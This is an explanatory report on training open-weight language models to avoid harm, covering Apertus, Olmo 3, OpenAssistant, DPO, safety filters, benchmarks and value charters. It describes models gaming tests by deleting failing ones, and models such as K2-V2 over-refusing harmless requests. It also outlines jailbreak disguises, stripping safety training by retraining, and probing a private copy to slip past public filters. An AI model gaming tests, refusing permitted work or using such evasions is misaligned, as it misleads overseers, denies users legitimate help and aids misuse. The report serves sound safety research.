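# Large open-source efforts to train AI models to avoid harm: feasibility, funding and open questions

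## What open models, harm and a public effort mean here

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Some developers let people use their models only through an app or a paid connection. Others publish the model itself, so anyone can download it, run it on their own computer and change it. Most developers of either kind train their models to decline some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. AI safety researchers have not settled how much that training achieves in a model that anyone can alter, or whether a large public effort could do it better than companies do on their own. The words "open", "harmless" and "public" each have several meanings in this debate, and separating them resolves some of the disagreement.

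### Weights, pretraining and post-training

A developer publishes a model as a file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as layers of small processing units, with a weight for the strength of each connection between them. The weights determine what the model outputs. During training, the model makes a prediction about an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats over an immense number of examples. Anyone who has a copy of the finished weights, and the fairly small amount of code needed to run them, has the model.

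Most of the learning happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage, when the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. For the biggest models, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has no consistent way of responding to users. In *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, an Interconnects podcast from early 2024, the host recalls that a base model would often answer "hello" with something resembling the weirder text on the internet.

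Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, then asks people to compare answers and adjusts the model's weights to favour the kind they prefer. The second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. Post-training takes much less computing power than pretraining but a lot of human labour, which is why volunteers could attempt it.

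ChatGPT is a system that combines several OpenAI models with a chat window, web access and other components. Such systems often include a filter, a program separate from the models' weights that looks for harmful requests or answers and blocks them. A published model may come with or without a filter.

### Open weights and full openness

People often call any downloadable model "open source". *Navigating the Open-Source AI Landscape*, a 2023 survey of such projects, applies the term to anyone who shares at least one of the weights, the training code or the datasets. This definition groups a company that publishes its weights but not how it made them with a laboratory that publishes everything. Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" for models like the company's. Their example is Meta's Llama family, which anyone can download, but under a restrictive licence and without the training code.

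The Swiss project Apertus draws the line more finely. Two universities, ETH Zürich and EPFL, lead it together with the supercomputing centre CSCS, and Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, divide openness into five parts:

- **Weights.** These are enough to run the model, study it and change it.
- **Data.** With the training documents in hand, an outsider can check what the model had a chance to learn, dangerous subjects included.
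- **Code.** This means the programs that prepared the data, ran the training and carried out the tests.
- **Recipes.** Another team needs the order of the training stages and their settings in order to repeat the work.
- **Values.** Apertus publishes a charter, a written statement of the principles that should guide the model's behaviour, and the smaller of its two current models went through a last stage of training devoted to it.

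An open-weight model needs only its weights to be public. A fully open model also comes with its data, code and recipes. The fifth part, a public statement of what the developer wanted the model to do, is unusual. It matters a good deal for harmlessness because without it, an outsider who sees the model decline a request cannot tell whether the refusal is a mistake or a policy.

Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models are increasingly rare and still trail open-weight models in capability. A public effort to make popular open models safer will therefore mostly work with models whose training data it cannot inspect.

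### What changes when the weights are public

A customer of a hosted model sends requests to a company's computers and receives answers, so the customer can use the weights only through the company. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the company's involvement. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences, and four of its points recur in almost every argument about open models.

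A developer may well supply a good outside filter with the model, but the filter is a separate program, and whoever holds the weights can choose not to run it.

The holder can also retrain the model to add new abilities or remove its safety training. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models whose makers have removed the safety training. Hosted models differ less from open ones here, because some companies sell retraining as a service, and several of the experiments that first broke safety training through retraining used those services. But a company that runs the retraining on its own machines can inspect the examples a customer submits and refuse the job.

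People can also use a downloaded model unobserved. A hosting company can ask customers who they are, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Nobody can do this for a model running on a private computer.

Anyone who holds a copy of a model can also keep it indefinitely. In 2022 the hosting site Hugging Face disabled GPT-4chan, a model that its maker had trained on an abusive message board, but according to *Navigating the Open-Source AI Landscape* the weights remained available elsewhere online. Bengio and colleagues regard such removal as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a motivated person will find a copy. Even that barrier looks weak for a major release such as OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

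Apertus tries to keep a little of the contact with users that developers lose when they release a model openly. Users must agree to an acceptable-use policy before they download a model, and the project uses the same download step to reach them about updates. The licence lets anyone pass on copies, so this step only affects people who go through it.

The same four powers also make open weights attractive. A clinic can run a model on its own machines and keep patients' records there. A researcher can examine a model's internals without asking its maker's permission, and a company that builds on a model doesn't have to worry that the supplier will withdraw it.

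### Three things that "harmless" can mean

Bengio and colleagues sort the dangers of AI partly by source, separating malicious use by people from malfunctions of the system. Harmlessness covers both, and it helps to divide malfunctions further by whether the model only produces text or also takes actions.

The mildest-sounding aim is to keep a model from hurting ordinary users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, though users hadn't asked for either. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues point out that it could do this because it hosted the model. With an open-weight model, it could only have published a corrected version and hoped that people would switch.

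A second aim is to keep the model from helping people who want to do harm. For example, evidence collected by Casper and colleagues indicates that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. In such cases the model does what the user wants, and the victim is someone else.

A model's own actions can also cause harm that nobody intended. Developers now connect models to tools for sending mail, running code or changing files, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have increasingly exploited loopholes in the tests that evaluate them. For example, a programmer might tell a model with these tools to make a set of failing software tests pass, and the model might delete the tests. The damage depends on what the model can access, and a model that could only produce text could not have deleted them.

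All three aims depend on the model staying as its developer released it, because safety training is only a particular setting of the weights. The aims differ in whether the person who controls the weights has a reason to change them. A user whom a flattering model might hurt gains nothing by removing the training that protects him, and a programmer who wants to keep her tests has no reason to remove it either. Someone making abuse images does have a reason to remove the training that stands in the way. Similarly, an outside filter can help people who leave it on but can't stop someone who has decided to turn it off.

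Studies cited by Casper and colleagues have found that even retraining with an innocent purpose can bring harmful behaviour back. A firm that adapts an open model to draft contracts may weaken its safeguards without noticing, and the firm's customers, who never touched the weights, will use the weakened version. Protecting ordinary users therefore requires safety training that survives routine adaptation, while stopping a determined person requires either training that survives deliberate attack or a model that lacks the dangerous ability. These are different engineering problems, and solving the first is weak evidence that the second is solved.

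### What a public effort could produce

A "large public effort" could mean a government programme, a foundation grant or thousands of volunteers. Its products matter more than its legal form in judging whether it would work. It could produce shared safety data, its own model, or tools and tests for other people's models, all free for anyone to use.

Safety data consists of examples that teach a model or a filter what to decline and how. The nonprofit LAION published an early, small example, OIG-moderation, in 2023. It labels a message from someone thinking of stealing $4,000 from their parents as "needs intervention". Any developer can choose to train a model on such data, but doing so doesn't guarantee much. In the Interconnects interview, Castricato complains that newcomers often add a dataset because it is labeled as safety data, without looking at its contents. He had also run experiments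 in which he removed a random tenth of a feedback dataset and trained again. The models behaved differently, and he had almost no way to tell which missing examples had caused the change.

An effort that trains its own model controls every stage, including what goes into pretraining. Public institutions have done this with Apertus, whose first generation, released in September 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) on a supercomputer at CSCS. But such a model protects only the people who use it, and they can choose a more capable one instead.

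Tools and tests avoid that difficulty because they can be applied to whatever model is popular. They include training software, filters and procedures for checking how a model behaves after someone has tampered with it. Casper and colleagues describe sixteen unsolved technical problems in the safety of open-weight models and find little research on safety tools made specifically for such models. A public effort would therefore have plenty to do without training any large model.

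### The volunteer projects of 2022 and 2023

Volunteers have already tried most of this on a small scale. EleutherAI began as a group on the chat platform Discord, using free computing from Google. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest open-source language model. EleutherAI's founders argued that safety researchers need access to weights, though the group held back some findings that it judged dangerous to spread. According to *Navigating the Open-Source AI Landscape*, it became a nonprofit institute with full-time staff in March 2023, funded by Hugging Face, Stability AI and others.

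GPT-NeoX was a base model. CarperAI, which started as a laboratory within EleutherAI, took on the next step, assistant training. In October 2022 it announced that it would work with several companies, including Scale AI and Hugging Face, to build the first open model trained with RLHF. It had just released trlX, a software library that let outsiders apply RLHF to models with billions of parameters (weights).

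CarperAI presented the use of RLHF in that plan as a safety measure that would "dramatically" reduce risks such as misinformation and social bias. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 307*, welcomed the plan for researchers' sake but argued that misuse would grow too, comparing a model with this training to a machine gun and one without it to a pistol. Both views can be right, because a model that follows instructions better is easier and safer for an ordinary user and also more useful to someone with bad intentions.

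In spring 2023 the promised model was still in development. The founder later moved to a new company, Synth Labs, while remaining a researcher at EleutherAI. In 2026 CarperAI still has fourteen models on Hugging Face and a paused demo of a chatbot called StableVicuna.

OpenAssistant, which began in January 2023, focused on collecting data. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, all but a few thousand of them written by people, with more than 13,500 volunteers writing and rating messages. Some volunteers played the user and some the assistant, while others ranked competing replies or scored messages for qualities such as politeness and harmlessness. Under the guidelines, volunteers playing the assistant were to warn about dangerous activities rather than refuse whole categories of request, and to decline requests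 that were illegal or highly inappropriate.

The crowd was large but not varied. Köpf and colleagues report that the annotators were 89.1 per cent male, with a median age of 26, figures that appear to rest on a survey with 270 respondents. A small number of enthusiasts supplied much of the material. The project released models trained on the result but advised people to use them only for academic research, because they might behave unsafely.

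OpenAssistant ended in October 2023. According to the programmer Simon Willison, in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, co-founder Yannic Kilcher declared victory because other teams were training on the dataset, and admitted that the project could no longer justify the burden of running its servers and moderation teams. The final version of the data, which LAION calls oasst2, is still free to download.

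## How a model is trained to decline harmful requests

Developers still train models on conversations collected by OpenAssistant, though the project has ended. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 7,132 prompts from that collection among the model's post-training data, and Xu and colleagues list 7,028 samples from it for Apertus 1.5. These are small fractions of mixtures of two to four million examples, and for requests about dangerous subjects both projects relied on answers from other language models. Olmo 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. Like Apertus, it is fully open, so outsiders can examine all of its safety training, from prompts to test scores.

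### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

Many current training methods descend from one that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. In some conversations, the workers asked for help with everyday tasks and picked the more helpful reply. In others, they tried to elicit harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The team then trained a separate preference model to predict which reply people would judge better, and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

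Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A model can avoid helping anyone do harm by declining every request, and the trained assistants sometimes refused to answer questions that only sounded dangerous. The team's data collection probably contributed to this, because workers marked the worse of two replies to a troubling message, which didn't show the model what a good reply would have been.

Anthropic published about 170,000 of these comparisons under the permissive MIT licence, roughly a quarter of them about harmlessness. In the accompanying notes, it warns developers against training a chatbot directly on the data. The warning makes sense because the better of two bad replies may still be bad, and a model that imitates it would learn to reply badly. Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 mostly reuse other people's prompts and pair them with newer answers.

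### Harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes

To train a model to decline harmful requests, a developer first needs a collection of them. Obvious ones are easy to write, but a model trained only on those may learn to react to particular words. Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) gives the example of someone asking how to "kill the lights", which a crude safeguard would block because of the word "kill". The training set therefore needs harmful requests paired with refusals and similarly worded harmless requests paired with proper answers.

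Training also needs disguised requests, because a model that declines a plain question may answer the same question inside a story or a role-play. Researchers call such a disguise a jailbreak. Ai2 built a program that finds disguises people have invented and reproduces them, and used it to create WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 training examples.

Olmo 3 takes its safety prompts from WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot, three public datasets by the same institute. WildGuardMix has 92,000 labelled examples in 13 categories of risk. The institute made it to train a filter, so the labels record whether a request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal, but its prompts work just as well for training an assistant. CoCoNot covers a wider class of requests that a model shouldn't simply fulfil, including those for information it cannot provide.

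Apertus 1.5 begins with a much smaller set from Llama-Nemotron, a public collection by the chip company NVIDIA. The table shows the amount of safety data at each stage. Each share is one published count divided by another. The first Apertus row excludes image and audio data.

| Model and stage | Safety examples | All examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
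| Olmo 3 Instruct, preference pairs | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, reinforcement learning | no safety category | 171,950 | – |
| Apertus 1.5, supervised fine-tuning | 13,765 | 3,707,851 | 0.4% |
| Apertus 1.5, reinforcement learning | no safety category | 349,300 | – |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, final charter stage | 8,354 | 8,354 | 100% |

The Instruct version of Olmo 3 answers directly, while the Think version writes out its reasoning first. Olmo 3 comes in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The "8B" in the last row means 8 billion parameters, and the larger Apertus model has 70 billion.

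A volunteer project could use most of this material without negotiating with anyone. Ai2 describes its releases as permissively licensed, and Ettinger and colleagues discarded training examples with non-commercial or unclear licences. Xu and colleagues publish a list of their datasets with versions and licences, and release the Apertus models under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and modification. Apertus already reuses Olmo 3's data for its preference-training prompts, including the safety prompts.

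### Imitating good answers

The first stage of post-training in both projects is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training by imitation. The developer gives the model a prompt and a finished answer, and the model assigns a probability to each token of that answer given the text before it. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. If a base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.05, that token adds about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the same token adds only about 0.1 nats.

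The model learns whatever the answers contain, so their source matters a great deal. For the Think version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues reused the safety prompts from their earlier project, Tülu 3, and had the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 write the reasoning and the answers. For the Instruct version, they removed reasoning traces and replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 with answers from GPT-4.1. They also cleaned their ordinary chat data, which came from real conversations with chatbots. A filtering step that removed exchanges tagged as unsafe cut one new batch of about 75,000 conversations nearly in half.

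Xu and colleagues found that the Llama-Nemotron answers included some refusals of harmless requests and occasional help with dangerous ones. They replaced the answers with new ones generated by gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model designed for classifying content, then had another large model check the results. A developer who had added the original dataset because of its label would have trained both faults into the model.

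Olmo 3 gives a rough measure of how much the answers matter. After SFT, the 7B Think model scored 65.8 out of 100 on the project's average of six safety tests. The team then started Instruct from this same model and ran SFT again with safety prompts from the same three datasets, and the score rose to 89.5. The second run used somewhat more safety examples and had no reasoning traces, so the new answers may not explain the whole difference. But DeepSeek R1 is a plausible cause of the low first score, since a 7B model trained to imitate R1 scored only 54.0 on the same tests.

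### Learning from a better and a worse answer

SFT only shows the model what to do. Preference training adds examples of what to avoid, by giving the model two answers to the same prompt and marking one as better. In 2022 this required a preference model and a round of reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can train on the pairs directly. For one pair, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) is

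L = −log σ( β · [ log( π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − log( π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) ] )

- x is the prompt, y_c the chosen (better) answer and y_r the rejected (worse) one.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y after the prompt x, and θ stands for its weights.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability according to the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage.
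- β is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss responds to a change from the reference model. With a larger β, a smaller change is enough to satisfy the loss, so the model stays closer to where it started.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. All logarithms are natural.

For example, a prompt might ask for help reading a partner's private messages. The chosen answer declines and the rejected answer explains how to do it. At the start, the model is identical to its reference, so both logarithms inside the bracket are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After some training, the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 4 nats, making it about 55 times as probable as before, and the rejected answer's has fallen by 6 nats, making it about 400 times less probable. The bracket is now 4 − (−6) = 10. With β at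 0.1, the loss is −log σ(1), or about 0.313.

The pair also has less effect on training as the model learns it. At the start, the loss falls by 0.05 for each additional nat of difference, but after the change above it falls by only 0.027. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong.

A weakness of the formula is that it uses only the difference between the two changes in log-probability. If the chosen answer had lost 2 nats and the rejected one 12, the loss would still be 0.313, even though the model would have become less likely to give the refusal the developer wanted. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which nobody has checked.

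Ettinger and colleagues use a variant that divides each logarithm by the length of its answer in tokens, so that long answers don't dominate. They set β to 5, but dividing by length makes the effective value 0.1 for an answer of 50 tokens, the same as in the example, and 0.01 for an answer of 500 tokens.

The formula works for any kind of preference, so someone has to decide which answer is better. Neither project asked crowdworkers to judge. For much of Olmo 3's data, the team took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B. This relies on a finding that the contrast between the two answers matters more than the quality of either. The method works well for mathematics, where the large model is usually right, but it is less obviously sound for harmful requests, because a more capable model may give more capable help. In a second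 batch for Instruct, GPT-4.1 graded four answers to each prompt, and the team kept the best and the worst.

Xu and colleagues collected answers from 24 models of very different sizes and had a large model grade them for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, but not harmlessness. Both Apertus models also went through an online form of DPO, in which the model in training writes several answers to each prompt and a judge model picks the best and worst based only on helpfulness. Safety scores still rose, by 3.9 points for the 8B model and 5.4 for the 70B. Perhaps the judge, which its developer had already post-trained, rated sensible refusals as helpful. If so, Apertus's standard for what counts as harmful came partly from another developer's model.

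### Reinforcement learning and the last stage

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a grade for each. The method in Olmo 3 samples eight answers to a prompt and subtracts their average grade from each grade. If three answers earn 1 and five earn 0, the average is 0.375, so the three good answers count as +0.625 and the other five as −0.375. Training then makes the good answers more likely and the others less likely.

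Both projects mainly reward work that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or code that must pass tests. Harmlessness can't be checked this way. A developer could use a filter as the grader, much as Anthropic used its preference model, but would have to include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because a model rewarded only for declining will learn to decline everything. Ettinger and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rewarded only precise instruction following. Instruction-following scores rose, but the quality of ordinary conversation fell. Mixing in other tasks prevented this loss.

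The projects also order the stages differently. Olmo 3 goes through SFT, then DPO, and ends with a reinforcement learning stage that has no safety category. Apertus 1.5 goes through SFT, a second round of SFT on very long documents, reinforcement learning and then DPO. The smaller Apertus model, with 8B parameters, finishes with a short extra stage that is based on the Apertus charter and uses only safety prompts.

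In the charter stage, the model first answers a prompt. A judge model reads the answer together with the charter and writes feedback on how the answer could follow the charter more closely. The team adds this feedback to the prompt and records how it changes the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer. The team then trains the model towards the changed probabilities when it sees only the original prompt. Xu and colleagues tried several sets of prompts, and a set of 8,354 prompts about value-laden safety questions worked best. A larger set brought no measurable benefit, which is encouraging for groups with little money.

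Both developers publish a version of the model from each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) used these intermediate versions to follow how post-training changes a model step by step, which outsiders can't do when a company releases only the finished weights.

### Filters that run beside the model

A company that deploys a model to customers can add a companion filter, a second model that checks requests before they reach the assistant or answers before they reach the user. Ai2 assembled WildGuardMix to train one such filter, WildGuard, which is small and free. Larger companies have since released others. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, published in October 2025, reasons about whether a message breaks a policy that the deploying company writes in ordinary prose. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, labels messages safe, unsafe or controversial, and one version checks an answer while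 the assistant is still writing it. IBM's Granite Guardian also checks for non-malicious faults, such as claims that the deploying company's own documents don't support.

With a filter, a company can change its rules without changing the assistant's weights. A pharmacy chain can permit questions about fatal doses that a toy shop would block. A filter can also catch harmful answers that the assistant's training failed to prevent. If an assistant gives a harmful answer to 4 per cent of harmful requests and a filter catches nine in ten of those answers, only 0.4 per cent of harmful requests would result in a harmful answer reaching the user. This assumes that the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, which is optimistic for WildGuard and Olmo 3 because both were trained on WildGuardMix.

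Filters also block harmless requests, and because most requests are harmless, even a low error rate blocks many of them. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones will stop 1,089 requests, of which only about 8 per cent are harmful. A bank might send flagged messages to an employee instead of refusing them.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that most closed models offered as a service come with built-in checks on requests and answers. Developers who build on open models have to assemble their own checks from tools that often duplicate each other and don't work together. Better shared filters would therefore help the many companies that want a safe product.

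Public filters would not stop a person who runs the model without one. A public filter may even help such a person attack a service that relies on it, because he can test disguised requests on his own copy until one gets through, and nobody sees the failed attempts. A filter has a more lasting effect when developers use it in training. The answers that gpt-oss-safeguard generated for Apertus shaped that model's weights, so they influence every copy, at least until someone retrains it.

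### What the safety tests show

Olmo 3's headline safety score is the average of its scores on six tests. HarmBench, for example, has 320 harmful requests on subjects from cybercrime to copyright. DoAnythingNow puts harmful requests inside a well-known family of jailbreaks. XSTest mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that resemble them, and WildJailbreak's test has 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 250 disguised harmless ones. The WildGuard filter grades the answers. Ettinger and colleagues report the results after every training stage. The table below shows them for the larger Instruct model, Olmo 3.1 32B, and higher is better in every row.

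| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six safety tests | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| HarmBench, safe answers | 90.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 |
| DoAnythingNow, jailbreaks refused | 93.6 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful requests refused | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| MATH, a mathematics test | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |

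Most of the safety comes from imitation. Preference training cut refusals of the disguised harmless requests from about 13 per cent to less than 1, but Olmo 3 then refused only about half of the disguised harmful ones. Qwen3 32B, which supplied many of the chosen answers, refuses 25.7 per cent of those harmful requests and answers 99.3 per cent of the harmless ones. Olmo 3 seems to have moved some way towards Qwen3 32B's behaviour. Repeating the training with chosen answers from a more cautious model would settle this, but the published results don't include that experiment.

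The finished model nearly always refuses harmful requests that are stated plainly, with an attack success rate of 4 per cent on HarmBench. The rate rises to 39.5 per cent on WildJailbreak, where requests are disguised, so someone who copies a good disguise from the internet has a fair chance of getting an answer.

The 32B Think model behaved differently, averaging 64.8 after SFT, 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. The team then ran the reinforcement learning for about three times as many steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think, which scored 83.6. Its refusal rate for disguised harmful requests rose from 25.6 to 71.7 per cent. The improvement is hard to explain because this stage had no safety category, and a developer probably can't count on repeating it.

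A model can also get a high average despite a serious flaw. K2-V2, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, averages 88.5, which is higher than Olmo 3.1 Think. It refuses 99.6 per cent of the disguised harmful requests but answers only 5.7 per cent of the disguised harmless ones. It might be nearly useless to a novelist or a security teacher, and five of the six tests barely detect the problem.

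The tests may have been easy for Olmo 3, since two of the six come from the same projects as its training data. Ettinger's team removed training examples that closely matched test questions, but the remaining examples are still similar in style to the tests. The 32B Instruct model still scored 91.7 on StrongReject, a set of jailbreaks that the team kept out of development, so the training does carry over to new ways of disguising harmful requests.

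Training a model to decline harmful requests teaches it when to withhold an answer but doesn't remove its knowledge. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of facts that bear on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, with four options per question, so guessing would get about 25 per cent right. Ettinger and colleagues count wrong answers as safe, and the 32B Instruct model was wrong only 33.5 per cent of the time. Its share of correct answers rose from 60.6 per cent after SFT to 66.5 per cent in the final version.

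The clearest published effect for Apertus comes from preference training, which raised its scores by 3.9 and 5.4 points. Apertus's scores can't be compared directly with those of Olmo 3, because Xu and colleagues use different models as graders. When Ettinger's team ran the first generation of Apertus through its own six tests, the 70B model scored 77.1 and the 8B model 71.1, well below the Instruct versions of Olmo 3. The Apertus team also tested version 1.5 by hand before release, on subjects that included weapons of mass destruction, hacking, child sexual abuse and bad health advice.

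### The cost in general ability

Ettinger and colleagues found that safety training had mixed effects on general ability when they tested it on versions of their previous model, OLMo 2. They started with a base mixture of 100,000 training examples and added as many as 100,000 more on safety. For a reasoning model, the average score on nine tests of general ability rose from 39.2 to 40.9. For a model that answers directly, the average on eight tests fell from 29.0 to 27.0, mostly because its programming score fell from 23.2 to 14.0.

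Data about following instructions cut the programming score almost as far as safety data did, to 14.6. But ordinary chat data left it at 23.2 and multilingual data lowered it only to 21.3, so displacing code data can't fully explain the drops, and the published figures don't show what else contributed. The trial was harsh, though, because safety examples could make up as much as half of the mixture, compared with about 5 per cent of the SFT data finally used for Instruct. In a separate trial of preference training, removing the safety prompts lowered the general average from 54.3 to 51.0.

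Apertus had similar results. Preference training raised the 8B model's average over the whole development suite from 49.3 to 54.8 per cent and the 70B model's from 55.3 to 61.2, with gains in mathematics, reasoning and safety together. In the charter stage, however, the model followed the charter better when it wrote the feedback on its own answers than when an outside judge wrote it, with a win rate of 73.2 per cent against 67.4, but this lowered its mathematics performance by roughly 3 per cent, and the team chose the outside judge.

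The project released its largest model, the 70B, without the charter stage of safety training because the stage had made the model worse at mathematics in trials. After the release, Xu and colleagues found that the cause was a mismatch in how two stages split text into tokens. With that corrected, the stage improved the model's adherence to the charter by 2.4 per cent and its coding by 1.1, but reduced its chat score by 1.2.

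## Who decides what counts as harm, and for which languages

Fine-tuning, preference training and filters all depend on someone deciding in advance which answers are harmful, and projects decide differently. Suppose a user asks how to climb the outside of a tower block without ropes. A volunteer following OpenAssistant's guidelines would probably have explained the danger and then answered. The Apertus charter requires a model to refuse requests that involve dangerous actions, even if they sound legitimate. A reply that warns the user and then answers would therefore be a good training example for OpenAssistant but a mistake for Apertus.

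A developer who never writes a charter still ends up with rules, because the safety data contains somebody's judgements. The Apertus team published its charter, along with a survey about it and the method used to score answers against it, so outsiders can follow most of the steps from the principles to the model.

### The Apertus charter

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* how the project team drafted the charter for the first Apertus models. The charter is a little over two pages long and has eleven articles, each with three to nine numbered clauses. The team drew on what it regards as Swiss constitutional values, including neutrality, federalism and consensus-building.

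Only Article 4 deals mainly with preventing harm. It requires the model to refuse harmful requests, protect vulnerable people (especially minors), correct dangerous misinformation and direct anyone who may hurt themselves to professional help. Other articles conflict with it. Clause 8.1, for example, requires respect for people's independent judgement and rules out paternalism, which favours answering an adult who asks how to fast for ten days, while Article 4 favours refusing. In such conflicts, Article 5 favours the least invasive option that still achieves the purpose. Here that might mean a serious warning instead of a refusal, though another reader could conclude otherwise.

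Some clauses are political. Clause 7.6 favours steady, careful steps over abrupt or radical change, and clause 7.5 favours local and decentralised solutions. Someone who wants to replace a dictatorship quickly could reasonably object to both clauses, though they may sound like common sense in Switzerland.

The team then surveyed 163 Swiss residents recruited through the online research panel Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zürich. About 88 per cent passed a basic attention check, leaving roughly 143 people. They rated how consistently a chatbot should follow each article. On average, 97.3 per cent of those who took a side agreed with an article, or 90.8 per cent with neutral and unsure answers included in the total. Article 4 had the firmest support, with 91.3 per cent wanting chatbots to always follow it. Agreement was lowest, at 92.6 per cent, for Article 6, which bars the model from giving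 licensed medical, legal or financial advice.

These results show that the respondents did not object to the general direction. But they were judging a finished text, and nobody asked them to apply it to a particular request. Although hardly anyone opposes preventing harm, people disagree about particular cases such as the ten-day fast.

### From principles to a score

A model can't learn directly from a list of principles, so the team had another model apply the charter. For the first generation of Apertus, that model was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and the team used it only on controversial topics, with an ordinary reward model for the rest. Qwen3-32B received the whole charter, a question and an answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 9. The score was the average of the nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen3-32B gave to each. For example, probabilities of 0.7 for an 8 and 0.3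 for a 6 give a score of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4. Qwen3-32B then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs, and the team trained Apertus on the results.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked the judge by having Qwen3-32B spoil a good answer in stages and testing whether the judge's scores fell accordingly. This is a sensible way to test whether the judge gives worse answers lower scores, but it doesn't test whether the judge applies the charter as a Swiss resident would. For a borderline request, the judge's interpretation is the one that affects the weights.

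For the newer models, Xu and colleagues measure adherence by how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a competing one, with a correction for length. The 8B model scored 33.4 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 34.3 after reinforcement learning, 56.8 after preference training and 66.7 after the charter stage. About two-thirds of the total gain came from preference training, in which the judge considered only helpfulness. The 70B model reached 72.2 per cent without a charter stage.

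This is probably because much of the charter describes good answers in general. Training that makes answers clearer and better reasoned will raise the score, regardless of how it affects the model's responses to requests about weapons. A high charter score is therefore weak evidence that a model handles harmful requests well.

### Rules written by the public

The Swiss survey asked people to approve rules that researchers had already written. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, went further by letting about 1,000 American adults propose rules for a chatbot as well as vote on them. Participants used Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote, where they contributed more than 1,100 short statements and cast about 38,000 votes. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers turned the statements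 with broad support across groups into a constitution. They trained one model on it and another on a constitution written at Anthropic.

The two documents overlapped by roughly half. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public document showed less social bias on a standard test than the other model, and did about as well in language and mathematics. Public participation evidently didn't badly damage the model, which had been a reasonable worry.

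It is harder to settle whether 1,000 Americans or 143 Swiss residents can represent a model's users. The American organisers matched their sample to the population on age, gender, income and region, making it much more representative than OpenAssistant's mostly male volunteers. But an open-weight model's users may live anywhere, and Apertus was trained on text in more than a thousand languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues themselves cite research showing that people's preferences about model answers vary substantially between countries.

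Defenders of a national charter can reply that other countries are free to replace it. The charter stage for the 8B model took two hours on 128 chips, and Xu and colleagues publish the training code. This reply works well for a country with a research computing centre, but less well for speakers of a small language who have neither the chips nor anyone paid to draft a charter. The Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the project, also plans to open its charter to revision by other institutions and the public.

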